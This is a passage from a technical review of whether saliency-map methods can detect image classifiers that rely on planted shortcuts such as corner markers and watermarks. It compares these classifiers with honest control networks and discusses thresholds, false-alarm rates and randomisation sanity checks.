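Real results are rarely this clear. Suppose that when the marker is present, its position gets 30% of the map's total in the cheating network and 25% in the honest one. When the marker is absent, that position gets 3% in both. Adding the marker therefore raises the share by 27 points in the cheating network and 22 in the honest one, so the cheat accounts for only 5 of the 27 points. Someone who tested only the cheating network would see the rise from 3% to 30% and conclude that the method had found the cheat.

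Birchfield's test covered three of the four cells. On marked images, the contrast between the two networks was very large, but it came from only one network of each kind.

The choice of output class needs more care with two networks than with one. For a marked cat, the cheating network predicts "automobile" and the honest network predicts "cat", so a program that explains the predicted class would compare maps for two different classes. Adebayo and colleagues advise explaining the marker's class, which fixes the mismatch. But a picture of a cat may give the honest network no evidence for "automobile". Grad-CAM would then return a black map and avoid a false alarm that it might have produced on a picture of a car. Marked automobiles are the better test, because both networks should classify them as automobiles.

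Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, turned the comparison between networks into a score. Like Li and colleagues, they pasted objects into scenes and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The score is the object's average importance in the object network minus its average importance in the scene network. To check that the two networks differed, they removed the objects. The object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about what guessing would give, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%.

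Yang and Kim considered requiring only a low value for the scene network, but rejected this because a meaningless method that gives every pixel zero would seem to do well. Subtracting one network's value from the other's gives that method a score of zero. However, the scene network is an imperfect control because it predicts different classes, so part of the contrast may come from explaining "bamboo forest" instead of "dog". An honest network trained on the same classes as the cheating one avoids this problem.

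### From a score to a flag

An average contrast shows that a method responds to the cheat, but anyone checking a particular network needs to decide whether that network cheats. To do this, the experimenter can compute maps for a fixed set of marked images, average the share of saliency inside the mask to get one score per network, and flag any network whose score exceeds a threshold. The hit rate is the share of cheating networks that the method flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest networks that it flags.

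The threshold has to come from a separate batch of networks. For example, the experimenter could train twenty honest networks, set the threshold just above the second-highest score, and then apply it unchanged to new networks of both kinds. Choosing the threshold that best separates the networks being tested makes even a useless method look good. Suppose that a method's scores are random numbers, and that there are $n$ networks of each kind. With the most flattering threshold, the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by an average of

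$$\frac{4^n - \binom{2n}{n}}{2n\binom{2n}{n}}$$

This is 0.31 with five networks of each kind and still 0.17 with twenty.

The sample size in this test is the number of networks, because maps from the same network share its quirks. One honest network may happen to have a filter that responds strongly to white corners, and a thousand maps of that network would repeat the same accident a thousand times. If scores vary between networks with standard deviation $\sigma_b$ and between images of one network with standard deviation $\sigma_w$, the average over $K$ networks with $m$ images each has a standard error of

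$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/m}{K}}$$

Adding images for each network shrinks only the second term. With $\sigma_b = 0.1$ and $\sigma_w = 0.2$, five networks with 1,000 images each give a standard error of 0.045. Twenty networks with ten images each give 0.026, from 200 maps instead of 5,000. Training networks takes far more computation than producing maps, which probably explains why so many tests use thousands of maps from one network.

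### What a flag is worth

In a constructed example, an experimenter tests a method on 20 cheating and 20 honest networks, and the method flags 18 of the cheating ones and 12 of the honest ones. The 90% hit rate would look excellent on its own, but the false-alarm rate is 60%.

Now suppose that someone uses the method on networks of which 10% cheat. Of 1,000 such networks, 100 cheat and the method flags 90 of them. It also flags 540 of the 900 honest ones. The probability that a flagged network cheats is therefore

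$$\frac{90}{90 + 540} \approx 14\%$$

The flag raises the probability only from 10% to 14%, which would hardly justify retraining the network. If the false-alarm rate were 5% and the hit rate stayed the same, the method would flag only 45 honest networks, and the probability would be $90/135$, or 67%.

The method with the 60% false-alarm rate is more useful when it doesn't flag a network. It leaves 10 cheating and 360 honest networks unflagged, so an unflagged network has a 2.7% chance of cheating. That figure applies only to cheats like the one in the test, on images that contain the marker.

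Hit rate minus false-alarm rate is a convenient summary, and here it is 0.3. The difference is zero for any method whose maps don't depend on the network, such as an edge detector or a copy of the image, provided that both networks receive the same images. If a method always returns black maps, both rates are 0%. If it always returns white maps, every network gets the same score, so a low enough threshold flags everything and both rates are 100%. An honest network is therefore a more general safeguard than a list of trivial maps, since nobody has to think of the trivial map in advance.

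The difference shouldn't replace the two rates, though. A method with a hit rate of 30% and no false alarms also scores 0.3. It misses most cheats, but its flags are always right.

Twenty networks of each kind is a small sample. If the method flagged cheating and honest networks equally often, a gap at least as large as 18 against 12 would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Low false-alarm rates are especially hard to establish. If a method flags none of five honest networks, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below 5% requires testing 59 honest networks and flagging none.

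### The hospital tag in networks that ignore it

Adebayo and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of cheating and honest networks. They used the three tasks described earlier, and each average covers five networks. The four attribution methods were the input gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They compared maps with the mask, or with each other, by structural similarity (SSIM), and defined four measures:

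| Measure | What it compares | Desired value |
|---|---|---|
| K-SSD (known spurious signal detection) | The cheating network's map of a marked image with the mask | High |
| FAM-GT (false alarm against the ground truth) | The honest network's map of a marked image with the same mask | Low |
| FAM (false alarm) | The two networks' maps of a marked image with each other | Low |
| CCM (cause for concern) | The two networks' maps of an unmarked image with each other | Low |

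The methods would appear to work well for the hospital tag if K-SSD were the only measure. The next table lists K-SSD and FAM-GT in pairs, with K-SSD first.

| Method | Bone age | Knee arthritis | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
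| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The cheating network's maps usually match the mask better, but the average gap over the twelve pairs is only 0.08. For the input gradient on dog breeds, the honest network's maps matched the mask better, at 0.76 compared with 0.71, a difference of more than three standard errors. Three of the other gaps, two of them on dog breeds, are about equal to their standard errors or smaller. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods also attribute importance to the tag when the network doesn't rely on it.

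Guided backpropagation has the highest K-SSD on all three tasks, so it looks best on that measure alone. But it also has the highest FAM-GT on all three, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that it is more prone to false alarms. The gap between its two scores is still the largest on average, at 0.13, compared with 0.04 for the input gradient, so with a suitable threshold it might separate the two kinds of network best. The published averages aren't enough to tell, because separation also depends on how much the scores vary from network to network. We also can't calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate from them.

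### How dark maps distort the comparison

SSIM makes these results hard to interpret. As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat scores of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and scores above 0.75 as high. They justify this by noting that two unrelated photographs score below 0.005 and two images of random noise score even lower. But the mask for a small tag is almost entirely black, so a black map scored 0.96 against such a mask in the earlier example.

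An FAM-GT of 0.76 therefore doesn't prove that the honest network's maps highlighted the tag. They may just have been dark. The reversed order on dog breeds could have the same cause. Where the mask is black and the map has a uniform faint brightness $h$, the SSIM formula reduces to

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{c_1}{h^2 + c_1}$$

With $c_1 = 0.0001$, a haze at 1% of full brightness, which no viewer would notice, halves the score. Suppose that, for the same 32×32 image with a 5×5 marker, the cheating network's map is perfect apart from this haze and the honest network's map is completely black. The first map scores about 0.52 and the second 0.96, although only the first highlights the marker. The share inside the mask would be 72% for the first map and undefined for the second, which describes them much better.

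Comparing FAM with CCM gives somewhat better evidence that the honest networks' maps responded to the tag, because both measures compare the same pair of networks. The two networks' input-gradient maps had a similarity of 0.37 on unmarked bone-age images and 0.51 with the tag added. Similarity rose in eleven of the twelve combinations of method and task, and the simplest explanation is that both networks' maps now had a bright spot in the same place.

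CCM is supposed to show whether the maps would alert a user who has never seen a marked image. If the cheating network's maps of ordinary images look like an honest network's, nothing in them will raise suspicion. Guided backpropagation, with similarities of 0.64 to 0.75, would clearly fail such a user. The other three methods have values between 0.32 and 0.42, but they wouldn't necessarily do better, because two honest networks trained from different random starting points also produce different maps. Adebayo and colleagues don't report how similar those maps are. If their similarity were also 0.37, the cheating would have left no trace in the maps. Comparing two honest networks would take little extra work, since Adebayo and colleagues have already trained five.

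For the blurred background, K-SSD never exceeded 0.35, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals this cheat. They may well be right, but the mask for the blur is mostly white, so the darkness of the maps, which raised the scores for the tag, lowers them here. For bone age, guided backpropagation drops from 0.81 with the tag to 0.13 with the blur, and much of that drop could occur even if its maps hadn't changed. The published results include no FAM-GT for the blur. If honest networks scored 0.05, compared with 0.13 for cheating ones, the maps would contain some information about the cheat.

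### Networks that cheat to different degrees

Another test uses a series of networks that rely increasingly on the marker. The marker should become brighter in the saliency maps from one network to the next. The test images stay the same, so a method that reacts only to the marker's appearance will make it equally bright for every network.

The experimenter still has to confirm that the reliance increases. Yang and Kim trained ten networks to name scenes. In the first network's training images, every bamboo forest contained a dog and no other scene did. In the second's, two kinds of scene had dogs, and so on up to all ten. A dog is less useful for identifying a scene when it appears in more kinds of scene, so they expected later networks to rely on it less. They checked by removing the dogs from the bamboo forests. For the first six networks, accuracy on that class fell by 19, 21, 15, 20,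 18 and 14 points. For the last four, it fell by two points at most. The ten networks form two groups, one that uses the dog and one that barely does, so their behaviour doesn't justify expecting a method to rank all ten in order.

In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) trained networks to tell horses from zebras. They placed a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra images and varied the share of marked images between training sets. They used a segmentation program to divide each test image into twelve named parts, such as eyes, mane, hooves and watermark. They then computed LRP maps, averaged the importance within each part, and ranked the parts. Averaging by name gives the watermark a single rank even though its position changes from image to image.

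The watermark became clearly visible in these rankings once about 15% of the zebra images had it. Accuracy stayed fairly stable up to 25%, where adding watermarks to the test images changed it by only 3.6 points, although the watermark already had an average rank of about 2.3 out of 12. When every zebra in training had a watermark, its rank was about 1.5 and accuracy changed by 50 points, so the network was recognising zebras by the watermark alone. Hinns and Martens conclude that their tables reveal shortcuts that can't be seen from accuracy. They point out that the source tag on the PASCAL horses appeared in about 20% of the pictures, which is between 15% and 25%.

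The rise in rank is good evidence that the maps follow the network, because the test images stay the same throughout. The claim that the maps beat accuracy is weaker, because accuracy is insensitive here. The network that relied entirely on the watermark was 100% accurate on the marked test set, so the horses in that set can't have had watermarks. The comparison therefore shows only whether a watermark helps the network recognise a zebra, and most zebras are easy to recognise by their stripes. Pasting watermarks onto horses, as the spurious score requires, might well have revealed the cheat at 15% or earlier.

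Hinns and Martens also chose to add "watermark" to the list of parts, replacing "neck", the least important one. Someone who didn't suspect a watermark wouldn't have that row in the table. Hinns and Martens apparently trained one network for each share, and they set no threshold for raising a flag, so there is no false-alarm rate.

The second experiment by Hinns and Martens is closer to a case where nobody planted the cheat. It used photographs of six activities that mostly appear in typical surroundings, such as climbing on rock walls. One network learned from these photographs alone. The other also learned from photographs with different surroundings, and some of its training images were randomly cropped and flipped. In the three activities that Hinns and Martens present, the person was more important in the second network, and rocks and water were generally less important. These changes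 were expected, but the cropping and flipping could have contributed to them. The second network isn't honest either, since it still relied strongly on the background.

When nobody can draw a mask, a third network can be used instead. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) trains a classifier to recognise the suspected shortcut, such as a patient's sex in a network meant to diagnose disease, and ranks image regions by their importance to that classifier. If the regions rank in a similar order for the suspect network, it may be using the shortcut. An honest network is still needed for comparison, because an attribution method that always gives the same regions high scores would produce similar rankings for any two networks.

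Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, tested whether the features a network ought to use lose importance as the network cheats more. Their method, also called Hide and Seek, produces a number for each named concept, such as "smiling", instead of a map. It uses a model trained on images and text to find the concept in a picture, covers that part, and records how far the network's probability for the class falls. This is essentially occlusion with the patch placed wherever the concept appears.

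Tokas and colleagues added a block of solid colour to training images at a fixed position, with a different colour for each class. They varied the share of images with the block from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, and trained one network for each share. As the share rises, accuracy on images without the block falls below accuracy on images with it, and a good method should then give the real concepts less importance. They correlated the average importance of all the concepts with this difference in accuracy. A correlation of 1 means that the two fall together perfectly.

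| Method | Faces (CelebA) | Everyday scenes (COCO-Stuff) |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| PCBM, three versions | −0.84 to 0.71 | −0.63 to −0.28 |

TCAV measures how sensitive a network is to a concept defined by the user's example images. PCBM trains a simpler model to imitate the network using named concepts. One version of PCBM gave the concepts more importance in the network that had learned only the coloured blocks. Tokas and colleagues explain that the imitation model produced arbitrarily large weights once the network's accuracy on clean images collapsed.

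Hide and Seek clearly did best, and a drop in the importance of real concepts could in principle reveal a cheat that the user hasn't thought of. But a method could pass the test while ignoring the concepts. If it gave every concept an importance equal to the network's accuracy on clean images, it would correlate almost perfectly. The test also doesn't check whether a method identifies the coloured block. And with eleven networks for each dataset, the correlation depends heavily on the few that cheat most.

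### Flagging single predictions

A rule can also flag a single image instead of a network. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) set such a rule in *Which Modality Decides?* for classifiers that receive an image and a text, such as a chest X-ray and its report. Their method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution, searches for small edits to the image and the text that change the network's answer. It then restores the original image alone, the original text alone, and both together, and measures how far each restoration moves the network back towards its first answer. This gives three numbers for every prediction: the effect of the image, the effect of the text, and the additional effect that occurs only when the two are combined.

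The rule flags a prediction if these three numbers are unusual for the network. Hasić and colleagues computed them for $n$ reference inputs and gave each input a typicality score $\rho$, which is lower the farther its numbers lie from those of similar inputs (they used the distance to the 25th nearest neighbour). The rank of a new input $x$ is

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{j : \rho_j \le \rho(x)\}}{n+1}$$

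An input that is less typical than all 200 reference inputs gets a rank of $1/201$, or about 0.005. The rule flags every input whose rank is at or below a chosen threshold.

In a set of handwritten digits, 2% of the images were given a 3×3-pixel marker, and another 2% had a line naming a site added to their accompanying text. In a set of chest X-rays, 6% were marked with a hospital's initials. Test inputs were kept only if the network demonstrably followed the marker despite contradictory evidence. The table shows the share of predictions flagged at each threshold.

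| Inputs | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no marker | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Digits, image marker | 86.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Digits, text marker | 61.9% | 73.8% | 81.0% |
| X-rays, no marker | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| X-rays, image marker | 93.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

At a threshold of 0.10, the rule caught every image marker without a false alarm, but the samples were tiny. Each group started with 15 digits or 10 X-rays, and the percentages average three runs on the same inputs. With no false alarms among 10 X-rays, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%. It probably isn't zero, because a threshold of 0.10 should flag about a tenth of all inputs that resemble the reference set. Inputs with markers make up 4% of that set, so even if they take all the lowest ranks, roughly 6% of ordinary inputs should still fall below the threshold.

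These false alarms also differ from those of an honest network. All the predictions in each test come from a single cheating network, so the figures measure how well the rule picks out predictions that depend on the marker. They don't measure whether it would flag the same X-rays in a network that ignores the hospital's initials. The rule also depends on the cheat being rare, and Hasić and colleagues warn that common shortcuts may look typical. Half the images in Birchfield's training set had the white square, so following it would have been the network's normal behaviour.

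## Checking whether the map follows the network or only the picture

A marker that stands out might light up in the map of any network, even one that has learned nothing. One check is to change the network and keep the picture. If the map stays the same, it contains no information about what the network learned. Another check is to keep the picture's content and change only the numbers that encode it, for example by letting 0 stand for white instead of black. If the marker then goes dark on the map, its brightness came partly from the encoding.

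### Replacing the weights with random numbers

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used an extreme version of the first check. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down until nothing the network had learned was left. They tested Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. At each stage they computed new maps for the same images and compared them with the original maps, using SSIM and rank correlation, which measures whether two maps rank the pixels' importance in the same order.

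Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not change even when every weight was random. The maps from the input gradient and Grad-CAM did change, so those methods passed.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result, as did the simpler method of multiplying each pixel's gradient by its value. In the maps of a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of layers, but the signs of the pixels' importance had changed. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The maps still looked alike when they took absolute values, so a user who saw only bright and dark areas might not have noticed that the network no longer worked.

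In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right, which it could do only by memorising them. On new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images. The input gradient's maps differed substantially between the two networks, and Grad-CAM's were more disconnected for the memorising network. But guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence, and integrated gradients still showed the digit's shape. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake the memorising network's integrated-gradients maps for legitimate explanations.

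"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector and found some of them strikingly similar. The most similar maps came from guided backpropagation and its variants, which also failed the randomisation tests. An edge detector run on a photograph of a bird outlines the bird, and someone who already believes that the network recognised the bird may mistake the outline for an explanation.

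### Why the picture shows through

A very simple network shows how a marker's outline can appear on a map without any training. The network slides one 3×3 filter with weights $w_{kl}$ over a grey image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. Adebayo and colleagues worked out the derivative of this sum with respect to the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

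Here $a$ is 1 where the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a flat area, such as the inside of a white square, all nine values of $a$ are the same, so the derivative is either zero or the sum of the nine weights. At the square's border, some values are 1 and others 0, and the derivative changes from pixel to pixel. If the weights add up to zero, as they do in many filters that respond to contrast, the map is blank in every flat area and can be bright only near edges. This is true whatever the weights are for. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers.

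Integrated gradients and similar methods also show the picture because they multiply gradients by pixel values. If a network's score is a weighted sum of the pixels with random weights, its gradient map is pure noise. With a black baseline, integrated gradients multiplies that noise by the image, so a white square on a dark background remains clearly visible. To measure this effect, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied ImageNet photographs by two different samples of random noise and compared the results. The two products of each photograph were similar because the photograph dominated both.

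### A task that makes both maps alike

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the maps for a trained network and a random one can look alike because of the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so both networks respond to it, and a method that highlights the digit for both may be right both times. ImageNet photographs have a milder version of the problem, since many show one centred object.

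They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on a part of the image that a random network wouldn't be expected to favor. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. On whole digits, guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random network. In another, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify which shape, if any, had been added, and both reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.

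Their third task used pairs of small photographs from ImageNet, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only five of the ten classes could determine the label, so the correct label for this pair was espresso and the baboon was irrelevant. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs when the network's weights were random or had been trained only on ordinary ImageNet images. After further training on the pairs, which brought accuracy to about 77%, the map highlighted only the espresso.

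These examples refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the network. They are weaker evidence that it would help find a cheat, because Yona and Greenfeld show example maps but don't measure how often the method succeeds. A method can also depend on the network and still highlight markers that the network doesn't use, as guided backpropagation seemed to do with the hospital tag.

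Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method independent of the network is useless for debugging it. But they worry that, with suitable tasks, so many methods pass the randomisation test that the test barely distinguishes between them. They suggest instead comparing methods on artificial tasks with a known answer. Planting a marker is based on the same idea.

### A test that noise can pass

Binder and colleagues object to the way the test rewards change. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that a method could pass by returning random noise. SSIM is the product of two factors, and if two patches have zero covariance, the second factor is

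$$\frac{c_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + c_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two patches. With $c_2 = 0.0009$ and a standard deviation of 0.1 in each patch, this is 0.04, so the similarity is close to zero and the method passes. The input gradient may owe part of its success to this, because gradients in networks with ReLU units often look like noise. The randomisation test therefore has a trivial winner too, just as L1 distance favours a black map.

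Binder and colleagues also object that randomising only the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. The network computes $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower part and $g$ is the upper part. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a patch of lake or grass, no choice of $g$ can make the network use it, and a faithful map has to stay dark there before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, connections that skip layers preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised individual layers, the scores for the 1,000 classes often remained correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should also have stayed similar.

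This objection doesn't explain guided backpropagation's failure in the original experiment, because its maps looked the same even after every layer had been randomised. But a ranking based on partly randomised networks can penalise a method for being right. Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the input gradient and integrated gradients in a test that covers parts of the image, although guided backpropagation did worse under randomisation. Several members of the group had developed LRP, and tests that alter the image also have faults, so their result doesn't establish which ranking is better.

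Another dispute is about whether to keep the signs of a map's values. Binder and colleagues cite work showing that integrated gradients passes the weight test if the signs are kept. The original experiment found much the same, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the map is the signed values or the brightness a person sees. A program that uses the signs can detect differences between the networks that a person can't see from brightness alone.

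Replications mostly agree about which methods react to random weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method it tested that leaves the backward pass unmodified was sensitive to random weights, although its similarity scores come from only ten images. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), gradient times input still showed a bird whichever layer of VGG-19 was random, while a modified version lost the bird at once. Given the objection about noise, this is little reason to prefer the modified version. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still uses the random-weights test, on the last three layers of VGG-16, but only as a complementary diagnostic because of the test's known shortcomings.

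For detecting cheating, the test is useful mainly when a method fails it. A network with random weights is a poor substitute for an honest network because it can't recognise anything. A method's maps could change completely when the weights are randomised and still highlight the marker in every trained network, including honest ones. Testing for that requires networks that perform the same task but have learned different things about the marker.

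### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark and colleagues trained such networks on 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. They made three versions of the dataset, which differed in which images had a light, translucent watermark. The watermark was a logo and some text near the top of the image, and it covered 12% of the pixels. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had it, so it helped predict the class. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it didn't help predict the class. In the third, no image had it.

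For each version, they split the photographs into training and test sets in five ways and trained five networks on each split. They tested the networks on all three versions and measured accuracy by AUROC, which here is the probability that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat.

| Watermark in training | Tested on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
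|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row lost 13 points when the watermark stopped predicting the class, so they relied on it. They also recognised the animals, since they scored 0.86 without any watermarks. The networks in the second row performed about equally well on all three tests.

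We can estimate how strongly the first group relied on the watermark by assuming that the "dog" scores for cats and for dogs are normally distributed with the same spread. The figures of 0.86 and 0.79 then imply that replacing a cat with a dog raises the score by about 1.5 standard deviations and adding the watermark raises it by about 1.75. These values would give an AUROC of 0.93 in the remaining test, close to the actual 0.92. So the watermark probably affected these networks' scores about as much as the animal did.

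### The mark lights up in every network

Clark and colleagues then computed maps for 1,440 test images, each with and without the watermark. They used integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a related method that approximates Shapley values), deconvolution, and two versions of LRP, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. They scored each map by dividing the mean importance within the watermark by the mean importance across the whole image, so a map confined to the watermark would score about 8.

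They set out what several explanations would predict. If the maps highlight what predicts the class, the ratio should be highest in the first group of networks. If the maps reflect suppression, the ratio should be higher in networks trained with the watermark on half of each class than in those trained without it. If the maps highlight whatever is new to a network, the ratio should be highest in the networks trained without the watermark. If the maps mainly reflect how conspicuous something is, the ratio should be high in every network whenever the watermark is present.

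The table gives the ratio for images with the watermark, averaged over cats and dogs. The last two rows are controls that don't use the network.

| Method | Trained with it on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Trained with it on half of each | Never saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.85 | 1.68 | 2.38 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.83 | 1.67 | 2.32 |
| LRP-ε | 1.91 | 1.71 | 2.25 |
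| LRP-αβ | 2.03 | 1.70 | 3.03 |
| Edge detector | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| The image itself | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Without the watermark, the same area scored between 1.0 and 1.2 in all three groups. With the watermark, it received roughly twice the average importance, whatever the network had learned. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied from image to image.

With every method, the networks that had never seen a watermark highlighted it the most. Any threshold low enough to flag most of the cheating networks would therefore flag these networks too. Novelty may explain part of the difference. Clark and colleagues conclude that the watermark is highlighted mainly because it stands out, though they don't rule out that its novelty or its link to the class also contributes.

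Clark and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explains. The presence of the watermark in the image explained 45% to 67%, depending on the method. The network's training data, either the 80/20 images or those with the watermark on half of each class, explained only 2% to 3%. They infer that the methods can barely separate the two kinds of network.

The 2% to 3% figure makes the methods look worse than they are, because half the images in the pool have no watermark, and on those the ratio is close to 1 for every network. Someone looking for a cheat would compare marked images. The published means and standard errors imply that, on marked images alone, the training explains roughly 9% to 19%. This means that if we pick a marked image at random for each kind of network, the cheating network's map has the higher ratio about 68% to 75% of the time, compared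 with 50% for a useless method. The effect is small, and it may be smaller still for a single network, because the published figures average five networks for each image. It also disappears if the honest network never saw the watermark.

### The same picture in inverted numbers

The second kind of check changes how the computer encodes the picture. Clark and colleagues normally encoded black as 0 and white as 1. For this check, they trained new networks on images with the encoding reversed. The new networks were about as accurate as the original ones and relied on the watermark just as much.

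With the new encoding, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε gave the watermark area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients did the same for networks trained with watermarks but showed no clear difference for the others. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more importance when the watermark was present. Clark and colleagues conclude that brightness influences most of the methods more than edges do, because the edges are the same under both encodings.

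A short calculation explains the reversal. Suppose a network $f$ receives an image $x$, and another network $g$ computes the same answer from the inverted image $x' = 1 - x$. Then

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i'} = -\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The input gradient therefore keeps its size and changes only its sign. A method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value gives

$$\left| x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \right| \quad \text{before and} \quad \left| (1-x_i) \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \right| \quad \text{after}$$

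The importance of a watermark pixel with a brightness of 0.9 falls to a ninth of its original value, although the two networks produce identical outputs. Adebayo and colleagues note that LRP-ε is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input in ReLU networks without biases, so its reversal is expected.

The two integrated gradients maps may both be correct, because they compare the image with different baselines. Each baseline was an image of zeros, which is black in one encoding and white in the other, and a white watermark differs greatly from a black image and hardly at all from a white one. But someone who uses the default baseline hasn't chosen which comparison to make. If a white marker is bright on the map under the ordinary encoding and dark under the inverted one, its brightness can't be a reliable sign of cheating.

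A second study by Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole images. They used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and stored each pixel as hue, lightness and saturation. In one version of the dataset, they darkened half the animals and lightened half the vehicles, so that lightness helped predict the class. In a second version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter, which made lightness useless for predicting the class. In a third, every image had the same distribution of lightness. Networks trained on the first version reached an AUROC of 0.97 on similar images but only 0.64 on the second version, so this cheat was stronger than the watermark.

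Darkness was as good a sign of an animal as lightness was of a vehicle, so a map that reflected this cheat should have made lightness important in both dark and light images. Instead, every method except deconvolution gave lightness more importance in light images and less in dark ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. Multiplying by pixel values would produce this pattern, since the average lightness was 0.67 in the lightened images and 0.33 in the darkened ones.

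Deconvolution gave the desired result. Lightness was slightly more important in both dark and light images when the network had learned to use it, and there was no noticeable difference when it hadn't. Yet deconvolution is closely related to guided backpropagation, which failed the randomisation tests, so failing one of these checks evidently doesn't predict how a method will do in another.

### How far the conclusion reaches

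Clark and colleagues say that the maps from all five methods depend mostly on the test image rather than the network. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published reply. Their evidence is strong given how they scored the maps, but a different score might have detected more of the cheat.

The most important choice was to take absolute values. Suppose the watermark covers two pixels. In the cheating network, both count as evidence for "dog", with values of +3 each. In the honest network, one counts for it and the other against it, with values of +3 and −3. The absolute values add up to 6 in both networks, but the signed values add up to 6 in the cheating network and 0 in the honest one. The signed values of integrated gradients add up to a change in the network's output, so their total inside the watermark might separate the networks well. Clark and colleagues took absolute values because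 they wanted to measure importance without choosing a class. Someone who suspects a cheat usually has a class in mind, and could add up the signed values without any new training.

They also left out Grad-CAM, occlusion and the plain input gradient. None of these methods multiplies by the pixel values, so the results for inverted colours don't apply to them. Occlusion is close to the behavioural test for a cheat, so it should distinguish a network whose answer depends on the watermark from one whose answer doesn't. But covering the watermark also hides any of the animal that shows through its translucent parts.

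Clark and colleagues ran all five methods with default settings, arguing that nobody can tune a method to find a marker without knowing what the marker is. That is a good defence for a test of ordinary use, but the results don't show how well the methods can work. The study also used only one basic architecture, a small convolutional network.

The cheat was only partial. If we use the same normal distributions as before and put the cat/dog boundary halfway between an unmarked cat and a marked dog, adding the watermark would turn about two thirds of "cat" answers into "dog". That would be a spurious score of around 0.66, well below the 0.85 cut-off for a cheating network in the hospital-tag experiments. A complete cheat might produce a clearer contrast. But the cheat in the lightness study was much stronger, and most of the methods still followed the image.

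Suppression might also explain the maps for the networks trained with the watermark on half of each class, since those networks may have used the watermark to recover the fur beneath. It can't explain the maps for the networks trained without watermarks, which had no chance to learn to cancel them. Those maps may still have been partly right, because the watermark did affect the output of these networks, whose AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the images had watermarks. Clark and colleagues don't report how often adding the watermark changed the predicted class. Even if the maps correctly showed this influence, a user would wrongly conclude that the networks had learned to cheat.

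### The horse pictures again

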